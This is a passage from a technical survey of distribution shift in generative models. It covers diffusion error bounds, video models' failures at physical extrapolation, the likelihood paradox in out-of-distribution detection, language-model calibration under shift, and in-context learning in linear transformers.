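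In the second term, the model's density is in the denominator, so the term becomes enormous if the model gives almost no probability to a region that P occasionally reaches. An estimate made only of noised training examples has this weakness wherever the sample happens to be thin. Luo and colleagues therefore add a wide bell curve, the "Gaussian blanket", with as much weight as M extra training examples. If every case lies within a fixed distance of the origin, they can choose M so that the expected second term is at most log(1 + (M − 1)/(n + 1)). The required M grows like τ^(−d/2), where d is the number of dimensions. For a fixed d, the expected KL divergence between the noised target and the generated distribution is then at most of the order of

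1/(n · τ^(d/2)) + ε²/τ

This result assumes that the reverse process starts from the model's estimate of the noised distribution at time T. Starting from standard normal noise instead adds an error that shrinks exponentially as T grows.

No other method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor, as long as t₀ is small, n is at least τ^(−d/2) and ε is at most √τ. To prove this for the shift term, suppose every training example is 0 and Q puts all its probability on either ε or −ε. Both targets are within ε of P, and the training data are identical in the two cases, so the model has to generate the same distribution for both. The two noised targets overlap only partly, so the model cannot match both. In the worse case, the KL divergence is at least ε²/(πeτ), however large n is.

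With t₀ = 0.01 and ε = 0.05, τ is 0.01005, the shift term in the upper bound is 0.25 nats, and the proved minimum is 0.03 nats. We can narrow this range in this simple example. A model that has learned P perfectly generates samples that follow a bell curve around 0, and its KL divergence from either target is ε²/(2τ), or 0.12 nats. The best compromise, an even mixture of the two targets, lowers this only to 0.11, so even unlimited data from P would leave an error of at least 0.11 nats. At 0.12 nats, someone shown one sample and asked whether it came from the model or the target would be right about 60% of the time.

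The cost depends heavily on how much noise remains when the sampler stops. For a shift of ε = 0.05:

| Stopping time t₀ | Noise relative to image, √τ | Exact KL for two single points, nats | Shift term in the upper bound, nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.03 | 1.25 | 2.50 |
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.012 | 0.024 |
| 1 | 1.31 | 0.0007 | 0.0015 |

Stopping earlier hides the shift, but only by leaving the output blurred with noise.

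Data and structure help reduce the learning term. Suppose each case consists of ten measurements and lies within √10 of the origin. At t₀ = 0.01, the blanket needs the weight of about 1.5 trillion examples, and with 100,000 training examples the bound on the learning term is 16.5 nats, which is too large to be useful. If P actually lies on a two-dimensional plane, a second version of the estimator can use half the sample to find the plane and the other half to learn the distribution on it. This lowers the bound on the learning term to 0.07 nats. The shift term for ε = 0.05 is still 0.25, because knowing the plane gives no information about where Q lies.

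Unlike distributionally robust optimisation, this estimator doesn't need a radius chosen in advance. It is within a constant factor of the best for every small radius, which suggests that guarding against a small shift in an unknown direction adds little to learning P well. Samples from Q show the direction of the shift, which is why adapting a diffusion model to a new domain can succeed where more data from P cannot.

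### What the theory leaves out

With probability n/(n + M), the rate-optimal generator outputs a training example with noise added. A model can therefore reach a near-optimal KL divergence by copying, and the theory does not establish whether a model produces anything new. Luo and colleagues show that a neural network can represent the required scores, but its width grows in proportion to the number of training examples. They leave open whether ordinary training would find a network that performs as well.

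The results also cover only one noising process. The improvement for low-dimensional data requires a flat subspace, while natural images are usually thought to lie near curved surfaces. The analysis treats sampling as continuous, so it omits the error from taking a limited number of steps. A numerical check supports the algebra, but its setup was much simpler than an image generator. It used a three-dimensional P with just four points and moved it in twelve directions. The errors stayed below the bounds and grew roughly with ε² once the shift was large enough to dominate.

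For images, a further difficulty is that the distance may not match what people see. If every pixel of a 256 × 256 greyscale image is raised by 0.01, on a scale from −1 to 1, no viewer would notice. But the image has moved by 0.01 × √65,536 = 2.56, and at t₀ = 0.01 the KL divergence is 326 nats. The coefficient of the shift term doesn't depend on the number of dimensions, but ε usually does. Many image generators add noise to a compressed version of the image, where the distances are different but aren't guaranteed to match what people see either.

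### Asking for something new

The lower bound depends on the model having no information about the direction of the shift. A prompt or an opening frame can provide that information. Suppose a video model receives the first three frames of a rolling ball and has to generate the rest. The ball may be faster than any in the training data, but the three frames show its speed, and the law of inertia determines what happens next. A model that had learned the law would make no error at any speed, however far Q was from P. These experiments change the condition the model receives and keep the law fixed, whereas the theory shifts the target distribution without giving the model any information about the shift. So the ε²/τ term can't explain a failure in these experiments, and a success wouldn't contradict it.

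But many rules fit the training data, as with the two sides of the street in the rubbish-collection example. The model's behaviour at new speeds depends on which of these rules the network and its training favour.

Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, studied this with a two-dimensional simulator. They trained diffusion models from scratch on simulated clips, so they knew what P contained. Only the component that compresses video was pretrained. In the basic scenarios, one ball moved at constant speed, two balls collided without losing energy, or a ball moving sideways fell under gravity. The model received the first three frames and generated the rest, and a program measured each ball's velocity.

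The largest of these models, trained on 3 million videos, had an average velocity error of 0.012 on constant motion when the ball's size and speed were within the training range. The measuring program alone had an error of 0.010 on perfect videos, so the model had almost no room to improve. Outside the training range, its error was 0.427, about 35 times as large. Increasing the training set from 30,000 videos to 3 million and the model from 22 million parameters to 310 million steadily reduced the error within the training range but not the error outside it.

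Models sometimes handled inputs outside the support of P correctly, though. Kang and colleagues trained a model on balls with speeds of 1.0 to 1.25 and 3.75 to 4.0, then showed it speeds in between. The generated balls tended to speed up or slow down towards one of the training ranges. When the researchers narrowed the gap, the model handled most of the missing speeds correctly. Adding some intermediate speeds to the training data also helped, even when the total number of videos stayed the same. For collisions, they removed square patches from the range of possible speed pairs. Errors were small in patches surrounded by training data and large beyond the data's outer boundary. Total variation is 1 in both cases, so it can't distinguish them. The errors depended on how near the training data were and whether they lay on all sides.

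The mistakes often looked like imitation of the closest training case. A model trained only on videos of fast balls moving left to right made slow balls move too fast. Another model, trained on the same videos plus their mirror images, sometimes made a slow ball reverse direction just after the opening frames, presumably because a fast ball going the other way was the nearest match.

To find out what counts as near, the experimenters trained a model on red balls and blue squares, then showed it blue balls and red squares. In all 1,400 tests, the model turned the blue balls into squares and the red squares into balls. Objects in the training videos never changed shape, but the model changed their shapes to match the pairings of colour and shape in those videos. Similar tests on other pairs of attributes showed that colour took priority, followed by size, velocity and shape, in that order.

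The models did much better on new combinations of familiar parts. In another simulated world, each video contained four of eight kinds of object, which makes 70 possible combinations. The researchers kept ten of these for testing and asked people to mark videos that looked physically wrong.

| Model | Combinations in training | Wrong on familiar combinations | Wrong on new combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
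| Larger | 6 | 3% | 67% |
| Larger | 30 | 3% | 18% |
| Larger | 60 | 2% | 10% |
| Smaller | 60 | 3% | 24% |

Kang and colleagues conclude that developers should increase the variety of combinations, not just the amount of data. That is plausible, but the number of videos also rose from 600,000 to 6 million as the number of combinations increased, so the table alone doesn't separate their effects. Other tests showed that a model could combine events it had only seen separately. After training on some videos of two balls colliding and others of a ball bouncing off a wall, it correctly generated a collision followed by a bounce.

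These models were tiny by current standards, and their videos contained little besides coloured shapes. The experiments show that a model can predict well in distribution, even after a hundredfold increase in data, without learning a law that extrapolates. They don't show how a large model trained on a vast range of real video will behave. More recent tests of large video models find some of the same weaknesses. *Apple-π* (2026), a benchmark of physical prediction, reports that video models generally do worse when several laws apply in sequence than when one does, since the model has to carry the position and velocity from one event into the next. They also do worse on real scenes than on simulated ones. The same laws apply in both, so this looks like covariate shift in the appearance of the scenes, although real footage may also be harder to follow or to score.

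### Physics inside the model

A model that generates impossible motion might still distinguish possible from impossible motion internally. *LikePhys* (2025) tests this with pairs of simulated videos that differ only in whether they obey physics, across 12 scenarios such as a swinging pendulum and a falling droplet. It checks which video in each pair a diffusion model assigns the higher likelihood. This measures the model's ability to recognise valid physics separately from its ability to generate it.

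In *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026) examined the network's internal activity. They ran the sampler backwards from a finished video to find the noise that would have produced it, and recorded every layer's output along the way. They then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of the recorded numbers, to separate possible videos from impossible ones, in which an object might vanish or change shape. Probes on the video model WAN-1.3B were right 81% of the time on average over two benchmarks, where guessing would give 50%. Probes on V-JEPA 2, which is trained to predict parts of videos in an abstract representation, reached 71%.

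The same probes were at chance on the compressed video that goes into the network. The compressed video does contain the information, because a decoder can rebuild the video from it, including the vanishing objects, so the network reorganises the information into a form that a weighted sum can pick up. The result also depends on following the sampler's path closely. When the backward run took 20 steps instead of 100, the probe's accuracy fell from 82% to 57%, even though the recovered noise still reproduced the video with only mild loss of quality.

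For clips of falling balls from the simulator of Kang and colleagues, linear probes could also recover each ball's starting position almost perfectly. Probes on WAN-1.3B explained 88% of the variation in starting velocity, and probes on two larger models explained at least 99%. So a model may fail to continue a ball's motion correctly even if it can represent the ball's speed. But the comparison is indirect, because the probes used complete videos, whereas a generator has to produce the missing frames. The probes were also trained on different models from the ones that failed in the original experiments.

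Esmati and colleagues describe the physical signal as present even when a model's output violates the same laws. Their evidence for the violations comes mostly from earlier studies. They didn't show that a model represented an event correctly and then generated it wrongly in the same scene. They tested the probes on held-out videos from the benchmarks used to train them, so the probes' accuracy under a shift is unknown.

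To test whether the layers affect generation, the researchers added noise to the output of one layer at a time and measured how much less plausible the resulting video became. In WAN-1.3B, disturbing the early layers did the most damage, although the signal was easiest to read in later ones. The plausibility score came from the probes themselves, so this is weaker evidence than an independent measurement of the motion would be. The result still shows that finding a signal in a layer does not establish that generation depends on that layer.

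### Changing the physics in the prompt

*A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) points out that an apple falling in a generated video may not show whether the model has captured the dynamics of the scene or just followed a prompt that mentioned falling. A better test changes a physical quantity, keeps the rest of the scene fixed, and checks whether the motion changes by the right amount.

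In *PhysResponse*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this for ten models that generate a video from an image and a prompt. They used 100 simulated scenes of everyday interactions, such as a sliding book that knocks over a can, and varied the gravity, friction or initial speed stated in the prompt. To find the gravity implied by a generated video, they tracked its objects, replayed the scene in a simulator at many values of gravity, and took the value that matched best. This works only if the other quantities are fixed. A sliding object slows at a rate equal to friction times gravity, so doubling one and halving the other would produce the same motion.

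On correct videos from the simulator, the method recovered gravity with an error of 3.6%, friction with 1.4% and speed with 1.1%. On generated videos, the lowest errors of any model were 73.5%, 68.7% and 53.5%. These errors count some videos whose motion was too slight or confused to measure as 100% wrong, so the correlations are easier to interpret. Within a scene, the rank correlation between the gravity in the prompt and the gravity in the video was between −0.13 and +0.16 for all ten models, compared with +0.77 for correct videos. In one example, MiniMax-H3, the best model on gravity, was prompted with the Moon's gravity of 1.62 m/s² but produced motion that fitted 11.8 m/s², which is above the Earth's 9.8.

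A model that imitates familiar cases would produce that example, since most videos show things falling on Earth. But the training data of these models are not known in detail, and the test doesn't establish that a given prompt is out-of-distribution. Language may also be part of the problem. Few captions on the web state the coefficient of friction, so a model could have learned a good deal about how friction affects motion without connecting it to a number.

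Li and colleagues also tested pairs of settings on either side of a critical point. In one scene, a faster book tips a can onto a shelf and a slower one leaves it on the table. A model that ignores the speed and always generates the same outcome gets one video in each pair right, so it scores 50% on single videos and 0% on pairs. Near the critical points, PhysRVG had exactly these scores, while MiniMax-H3 got 67% to 70% of single videos right but only 19% to 23% of pairs, depending on the style of prompt. Independent coin flips would get 25% of the pairs right, and only Wan2.2-I2V-A14B did better, with 31% and 42%.

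Some of those prompts described the expected outcome. When prompts left it out, no model got more than 12% of the pairs right, so some of the earlier successes probably came from following the text, as with the apple. These scores are less certain than the measurements of gravity on correct videos because they rest on 51 pairs of videos and an automatic judge that agreed with human labels 79% of the time.

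A correct outcome was also weak evidence of correct motion. Both outcome and motion measurements were available in 2,385 gravity cases. In 929 of these, the video had the right outcome despite a large error in gravity, and in 48 it had nearly the right gravity but the wrong outcome. Standard measures of visual similarity were even weaker evidence. A video that repeated the first frame matched the reference more closely, pixel by pixel, than any model's output did. PhysRVG, whose objects hardly moved, scored best of the ten models on that measure.

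The survey *World Models* (2026) concludes that video models capture regularities that are consistent with physics, such as objects generally falling, without enforcing physical laws as hard constraints. The experiments fit that description but don't show that the limits are permanent. Li and colleagues trained a 5-billion-parameter version of Wan2.2 further on simulated videos with stated physical values, then tested it on four types of interaction left out of that training. Its gravity error fell from 140% to between 40% and 69%, depending on the version, and its speed error fell from 93% to between 13% and 16%. Accuracy on pairs of outcomes improved in some versions and got worse in others. The four types of interaction involved no new objects and no values outside the training range, so they tested new combinations of familiar parts rather than extrapolation to new speeds or strengths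 of gravity. The much smaller models of Kang and colleagues had also improved on new combinations.

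## Can a generative model tell that an input is unlike its training data?

Some generative models can compute the likelihood of any input. Training raises the probability of inputs like the training data and, because probabilities must add up to one, lowers the probability of others. An input with unusually low likelihood should therefore be out-of-distribution. In 1994, Christopher Bishop proposed using density models to detect such inputs.

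Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, showed that a model can assign higher likelihood to images unlike its training data than to new images that resemble it. They worked mainly with normalizing flows, networks that turn an image into random noise by reversible steps and so give an exact density for every image. They trained a flow called Glow on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles, then tested it on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. Each image consists of 3,072 numbers (32 × 32 pixels in three colours), and the score is the negative log-likelihood in bits per number, so lower scores mean higher likelihood. New CIFAR-10 images averaged 3.46 bits, while SVHN images averaged 2.39. Over a whole image the gap is about 3,300 bits, so the density of a typical SVHN image was around 2³³⁰⁰ times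 that of a typical CIFAR-10 image.

The same thing happened with a model trained on pictures of clothes (FashionMNIST) and tested on handwritten digits (MNIST). It also happened with two other kinds of model, including PixelCNN, which generates an image one pixel at a time, much as a language model generates text. Averaging five separately trained flows made almost no difference. This failure became known as the likelihood paradox.

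Flagging high likelihoods instead of low ones would not fix the problem, because a flow trained on house numbers gives lower likelihoods to CIFAR-10 photographs. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, measured both directions with a different flow. They used AUROC, the probability that a random familiar image scores higher than a random unfamiliar one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The AUROC was 0.026 when the flow was trained on photographs and tested against house numbers, and 0.997 with the datasets swapped. Someone who doesn't know what the unfamiliar data will look like therefore can't know whether to flag high or low likelihoods.

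### Why simple images score high

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, explain the paradox with a standard formula. Let P̂ be the model's distribution and p̂ its density. The average log-likelihood of data from Q is

E_Q[log p̂(x)] = −H(Q) − KL(Q‖P̂)

Here H(Q) is the entropy of Q, the average of −log q(x), which is larger when Q is more spread out. The KL term lowers the average score when Q differs from the model, as the alarm requires. But the entropy term does not depend on the model, and it makes the average score higher when the cases in Q are much alike. If Q has much lower entropy than P, its data can score higher on average than data from P, even when the model has learned P perfectly.

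For example, suppose that P consists of 3,072 independent numbers, each from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Q is the same but with standard deviation ½. The entropy of Q is lower by 3,072 × log 2, or 2,129 nats, and KL(Q‖P) is only 977 nats. Data from Q therefore score 1,152 nats higher on average under a perfect model of P. The scores vary little around their averages. By Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a random quantity is far from its mean, a random case from Q scores higher than a random case from P at least 99.8% of the time.

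The image datasets resemble this example. House numbers have roughly the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 photographs but vary less. Nalisnick and colleagues could raise the likelihood of either set by fading its images towards grey, and images of a single flat colour scored best, at 0.59 bits. Kim and Yoon added random noise to the house numbers, which increases their entropy. A little noise raised the AUROC from near 0 to near 1, though the pictures still showed house numbers. The noise also changes the KL term, so this experiment doesn't isolate the effect of entropy, but it does show that the score depends little on what a picture shows.

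Entropy can't be the whole explanation, as Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem acknowledge. If photographs of animals and vehicles never look like house numbers, their distribution P doesn't overlap with the house-number distribution Q, so KL(Q‖P) is infinite. A perfect model would then give house numbers a density of zero. Real models give them a high density, so they must have learned P imperfectly.

### High density, almost no probability

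Glow gives house numbers a higher density than it gives photographs, but none of the images it generates look like house numbers. This is possible because the probability of a region is its density multiplied by its volume, and in a high-dimensional space the volume can matter more than the density.

A standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions has its highest density at the origin, but almost none of its samples fall near there. The log density falls by half the squared distance from the origin, and for a random sample the squared distance is a sum of 3,072 terms that average 1 each. A typical sample is therefore at a distance of √3,072, or about 55, and its log density is about 1,536 nats below the maximum. Nearly every sample lies between 53 and 58 from the origin. The density is far higher closer in, but that region has too little volume to contain many samples. If the origin represents a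 plain grey image, the model gives that image the highest density but will never generate it.

*A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) applies the same reasoning to data that vary in only a few directions. Suppose a model's density in three dimensions has two separate parts, a thin sheet with 99.99% of the probability and a thread with 0.01%. The sheet has a standard deviation of 1 in two directions and one millionth in the third, while the thread has a standard deviation of 1 in one direction and one millionth in the other two. Being thin in one more direction multiplies the thread's density by a million, while its smaller share of the probability divides it by ten thousand. So the density at the centre of the thread is about 100 times that at the centre of the sheet, but only one sample in 10,000 comes from the thread.

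If all the real data lie on the sheet, the thread is a mistake by the model, but it adds only 0.0001 nats to KL(P‖P̂), the part of the training loss that the model can reduce, so training does almost nothing to remove it. This would also explain why the paradox does not occur in reverse. To give a high density to unfamiliar data that vary in more directions than the training data, a model would have to give them a large share of its probability, and it would then generate them.

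The geometry doesn't explain why the thin region of high density contains house numbers in particular. Kamkari and colleagues point to earlier studies of flows, which found that these networks respond mainly to fine local detail and correlations between neighbouring pixels, which are common to most images, whatever they show. *Resultant* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) still describes the cause of the paradox as unresolved.

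### Better tests and where they fail

If familiar data have typical likelihoods instead of high ones, a detector should flag inputs whose likelihood is too high as well as those whose likelihood is too low. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, turned this into a statistical test that measures how far the average log-likelihood of a batch of inputs is from the average for the training data. They set the limit on this distance by drawing many batches from familiar data kept out of training and choosing a value that 99% of the batches stayed within.

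With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of pairs of house-number images and every batch of ten, while wrongly flagging about 1% of CIFAR-10 batches. Large batches help because averaging removes most of the variation between images. But every image in the batch must come from the same source, and a deployed system often has to judge one input at a time.

The test also fails when unfamiliar data have typical likelihoods. Glow trained on celebrity faces gave CIFAR-10 photographs almost the same range of likelihoods as new faces, so no threshold could have separated the two. For the same reason, the test flagged only 1% of batches of 25 pictures of letters when it used a PixelCNN trained on clothes. With a different model trained on the same clothes, it flagged 99% of pairs of letters. In the bell-curve example, an input with one number set to 55.4 and the other 3,071 set to zero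 would pass because its likelihood is typical, though in practice no sample would look like that.

A second approach is to subtract the log-likelihood under a reference model R, such as one trained on a broad collection of images. The entropy of Q then cancels:

E_Q[log p̂(x) − log r(x)] = KL(Q‖R) − KL(Q‖P̂)

A correction for complexity works similarly but uses the compressed image's file size instead of a reference model. With either approach, if the reference R describes the unfamiliar data badly, KL(Q‖R) is large and the score goes up when it should go down.

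Kamkari and colleagues instead estimate an input's local intrinsic dimension, the number of directions in which one can move from it and stay where the model's density is high. This is two on the sheet and one on the thread. For a flow, they count the directions in which a small change to the noise noticeably changes the image. For a diffusion model, they use the score function, which points straight back towards the sheet when evaluated near it. They subtract the number of independent directions in which the scores point from the total number of dimensions to get the estimate. Their test flags an input if either its likelihood or its local dimension is low.

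This raised the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against house numbers from 0.063 to 0.936 with a flow and from 0.064 to 0.944 with a diffusion model. For CIFAR-10 against celebrity faces, the AUROC reached only about 0.65 with either model. These figures also use the best pair of limits for each false-alarm rate, which nobody could choose without having seen the unfamiliar data.

Kim and Yoon compared several of the other tests on ten pairs of datasets. These are the AUROCs for five of the pairs:

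| Trained on | Tested against | Likelihood | Complexity correction | Typicality | Likelihood ratio | Similarity alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.03 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-10 | Celebrity faces | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.36 | 0.70 | 0.99 |
| Celebrity faces | CIFAR-10 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.18 | 1.00 |
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
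| Handwritten digits | Clothes | 0.98 | 0.34 | 0.97 | 0.09 | 1.00 |

The corrections fix the well-known failure in the first row, but two of them fail in the last, where plain likelihood works well. Kamkari and colleagues had found the same pattern in 2024 and suggested that researchers had fitted their methods to the famous hard cases.

The scores in the last column come from comparing each image with the most similar training image, using the internal features of a classifier already trained on a large collection of labelled photographs. No generative model is involved. Kim and Yoon's own method adds noise to an image in proportion to its dissimilarity from the training data and then takes the flow's likelihood. On the first pair it scored 0.992, slightly below the 0.995 for similarity alone. When they discarded the image and gave the flow only the noise, the score was 0.994. On these pairs,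 the flow's likelihood added nothing to what the classifier's features already provided. It did help when they simulated a much weaker similarity signal, but only with flows trained on house numbers, where likelihood already works.

*A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) criticises likelihood-based tests more generally for relying on one or a few summary numbers, when the model contains far more information about each input.

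### From images to text

The paradox seems to be unusual in tabular data. *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (2026) investigates why. The theory suggests a similar problem for language models, but the experiments above don't test this.

The entropy formula holds for text as well as for images. In a "language" where each text is 100 tosses of a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, the most likely text is 100 heads in a row, but it comes up only about once in 38,000 attempts. A typical text has around ten tails, and any particular text with ten tails is about 3.5 billion times less likely than all heads. An alarm for low likelihood would never flag the all-heads text, even if it arrived many times in a row. For a language model, the equivalent might be a prompt that repeats one phrase for a whole page. After a few repetitions the next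 word is easy to predict, so the likelihood per word is high, though hardly any real document looks like that. A list of telephone numbers would have a low likelihood because digits are hard to predict, even if the training data were full of such lists.

An image model assigns each image a probability density, which can be arbitrarily high in a tiny region even if the model almost never generates images there. This has no exact counterpart in text, because a language model assigns each text an actual probability, which can't exceed 1. If the model gives a text a probability of 1%, it will write that text 1% of the time.

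### An unfamiliar input is not a wrong answer

Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would flag some correct answers and miss some errors. A language model may correctly add two numbers that never appeared together in its training data, yet get an obscure person's birthday wrong even though the question has an ordinary form. Under conditional shift, the correct answer to an input changes, but nothing in the input shows this. For example, the prompt "a new phone" was as ordinary in 2003 as it is today, but it now refers to a different kind of phone.

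Researchers also make the reverse mistake when they use uncertainty about an answer to detect unfamiliar inputs. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is wrong in principle for image classifiers. A classifier trained on cats and dogs has learned only what separates cats from dogs. If an aeroplane has more of the features that indicate a dog than a cat, the classifier may label it a dog with high confidence. A blurry photograph that could show either animal produces an uncertain label even if the training data contained many like it.

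Comparing internal features, which worked well in the table above, has a related weakness. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tried to detect dogs by how far their features lay from those of the training images. The AUROC was 0.537, barely better than guessing, because the classifier's training had not required it to tell cats from dogs. When they tested larger classifiers trained on ImageNet, using only the most useful features raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average, but features chosen to detect one unfamiliar dataset made detection worse on others.

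For someone who relies on a model's answers, the more useful question is usually whether an answer is wrong, whatever the reason.

### Does confidence warn of errors?

A language model gives a probability to each token it writes, and the probability of the answer can serve as a measure of confidence. This is different from asking an agent to rate its own work. Confidence can be useful for ranking answers, if right ones tend to have higher confidence than wrong ones. It can also be calibrated, so that answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. A model can do one without the other. For example, if it is right 42% of the time and gives every answer a confidence of 42%, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help find the mistakes.

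*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) tested how well scores rank right answers above wrong ones for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024, on five tasks with two shifts each. In one task, the model judges whether a price lies between two others, and the shifts replace the dollar sign with a lira sign or add typos. These are covariate shifts because the right answers stay the same. The AUROC here is the probability that a right answer scores higher than a wrong one.

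Confidence became less informative under most of the shifts. In the price task, its AUROC fell from 0.79 to 0.63 when the currency changed. In a task where the model completes sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to", the AUROC fell from 0.94 to 0.77 when the names came from another language, and to 0.65 when the sentences were rephrased. The results also depended on which tokens the researchers counted. In an instruction-following task, confidence on the answer tokens alone had an AUROC of 0.93 after one shift and 0.49 after the other.

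A common alternative is to train a probe on the network's internal activity to predict whether the answer is right. In the price task, a probe on the last token of the prompt reached an AUROC of 0.96 on familiar prompts but only 0.63 when the currency changed. The probe had apparently learned features that correlated with correct answers in the original prompts but did not cause them.

Huang and colleagues therefore looked for the activity that produces the answer. In the sentence task, part of the network's activity records whether the answer is the first or the second name. When the model answers a new prompt, the researchers copy that activity into its runs on other prompts that it is known to handle correctly. If it answered the new prompt with the first name, the copied activity should make it choose the first name in those runs too. If this happens consistently, the answer probably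 came from the mechanism that usually gives correct answers, so the method predicts that the answer is right.

This method, called counterfactual simulation, was the best predictor for eight of the ten shifts. It scored 0.997 for names from another language and 0.86 for the change of currency. The gain was smaller on tasks that mostly require recalling facts. When the researchers added distracting text to multiple-choice exam questions, the method scored 0.81 and confidence scored 0.77. On the original questions, confidence did slightly better. The method also requires a known mechanism, and researchers have worked these out for only a few simple tasks. It takes several extra runs of the model for every answer. Huang and colleagues deliberately chose shifts that lowered accuracy, so their results don't show how well confidence works under milder ones.

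Calibration also gets worse under shift. In *Bayesian-LoRA*, Lin, Guan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the 2023 model Llama-2-7B on elementary science questions. They tested it under a small shift, using two other sets of science questions, and a larger one, using exam questions in computer science, engineering, law and health. To calculate expected calibration error, they sorted the answers into 15 groups by confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups, giving larger groups more weight.

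Ordinary fine-tuning used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. The fine-tuned model's calibration error was 9.8 percentage points on the original kind of question and between 34 and 38 on the four exam subjects. In computer science, the model was right 42% of the time with a calibration error of 34 points, so its average confidence was about 76% if the error was all overconfidence. Calibration can worsen even when accuracy doesn't. On the easier of the two other science sets, accuracy was 77.7%, the same as on the original questions, but the calibration error rose to 15.8 points.

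Bayesian-LoRA learns a probability distribution over the additional weights instead of a single value for each. It answers every question with four sets of weights drawn from that distribution and averages the resulting probabilities, so disagreement between the four lowers the confidence. Lin and colleagues compared it with several simpler corrections. Temperature scaling makes all the probabilities less extreme by one fixed amount, chosen after training. The Laplace method also works after training and estimates how far the weights could have moved without fitting the data much worse. Averaged over the datasets in each group, the calibration errors in percentage points were:

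| Method | Original questions | Small shift | Large shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 9.8 | 19.0 | 35.5 |
| Temperature scaling | 7.2 | 7.9 | 18.2 |
| Laplace | 3.5 | 4.3 | 17.2 |
| Bayesian-LoRA | 5.7 | 6.7 | 15.2 |

Bayesian-LoRA has the lowest average calibration error under large shifts, but the Laplace method is better on the original questions, under small shifts and in engineering. Temperature scaling, by far the simplest of the three, achieves most of the improvement under large shifts. None of them comes close to restoring the calibration the model had on familiar questions. Accuracy under large shifts hardly changes. In law it is 37.4% with ordinary LoRA and 37.9% with Bayesian-LoRA, so the benefit there is mainly a more accurate estimate of how often the model is wrong.

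## When does learning from examples in the prompt survive a shift?

Fine-tuning adapts a model to a new task by changing its weights. With in-context learning, the weights stay the same, and the model works out the task from a few solved examples in the prompt. This might help with conditional shift. In the rubbish-collection example, giving the model the collection day for one odd-numbered house might be enough for it to infer the day for the whole odd side. But the model learned from its training data how to use examples, and that skill can also fail under a shift.

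Most of the theory uses a setup from 2022. Researchers take a transformer, the network design behind nearly all large language models, and train it on regression problems instead of text. Each prompt is a list of solved examples followed by an input with no output:

x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂, …, x_N, y_N, x_query

Each x is a list of d numbers, and each output is a weighted sum of them, y = w · x. The weights w define the task. Every prompt uses a new w that the network isn't given, so the network has to learn a general procedure for predicting outputs from examples.

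Relative to training, a task shift changes the distribution of w, and an input shift changes the distribution of the x's. A new w changes the correct output for a given x, which would be conditional shift for an ordinary regression model. For a model that reads the whole prompt, the same change can be covariate shift if the prompt has at least d independent examples without noise, because these determine w and therefore the answer. With fewer examples, the best guess also depends on how common each task is, so a task shift changes the best guess too.

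### A model that memorised its training covariance

Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023), in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, worked out exactly what a very simple transformer learns. Attention is the operation by which a transformer combines information from different places in the prompt. Their network has one layer of linear attention, which omits the softmax, the function that normally turns attention scores into positive weights that add up to one. They proved that training leads to the formula

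prediction = x_query · Γ⁻¹ · (average of y times x over the examples)

Here Γ is a matrix that stays fixed after training. If the training prompts were long, Γ is close to Λ, the covariance matrix of the training inputs, which describes how much each number in x varies and how the numbers vary together.

Since y = w · x, the average of y times x in a long prompt is close to the covariance of the prompt's inputs multiplied by w. If that covariance equals the training covariance Λ, multiplying by Λ⁻¹ cancels it and leaves w.

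Suppose each input is a single number with mean 0 and variance 1, and the task is y = 3x. The average of xy is about 3, so for a query of 2 the model correctly predicts 6. If the task is y = −50x, the average is −50 and the model correctly predicts −100, even though the training weights came from a standard bell curve and were practically never that large. If the outputs are noisy or don't follow a straight line, the model comes close to the best straight-line fit. An unusual query does no harm either, because the estimate of w depends only on the examples.

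If the inputs in the prompt have variance 4 and the task is still y = 3x, the average of xy is 12, so the model predicts 24 for a query of 2, four times the correct answer. Ordinary least squares, the textbook method for fitting a line, would divide 12 by the variance of the inputs in the prompt and get the right answer, but the model divides by the variance of its training inputs. More examples don't help, because they only bring the average of xy closer to 12. A change of units can also cause this error. A model trained on lengths in feet would give predictions 144 times the correct values if the same lengths were given in inches.

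The proof assumes Gaussian inputs with the same covariance in every training prompt, an unlimited supply of training tasks, infinitely small training steps and a particular kind of initial weights. Accurate predictions also require long training prompts. With 20 numbers per input, each of variance 1, and 40 examples per training prompt, Γ is 1.525 times the identity matrix instead of the identity matrix itself. Predictions would then be about a third too small, even with an endless test prompt. With 1,000 examples per training prompt, they would be about 2% too small.

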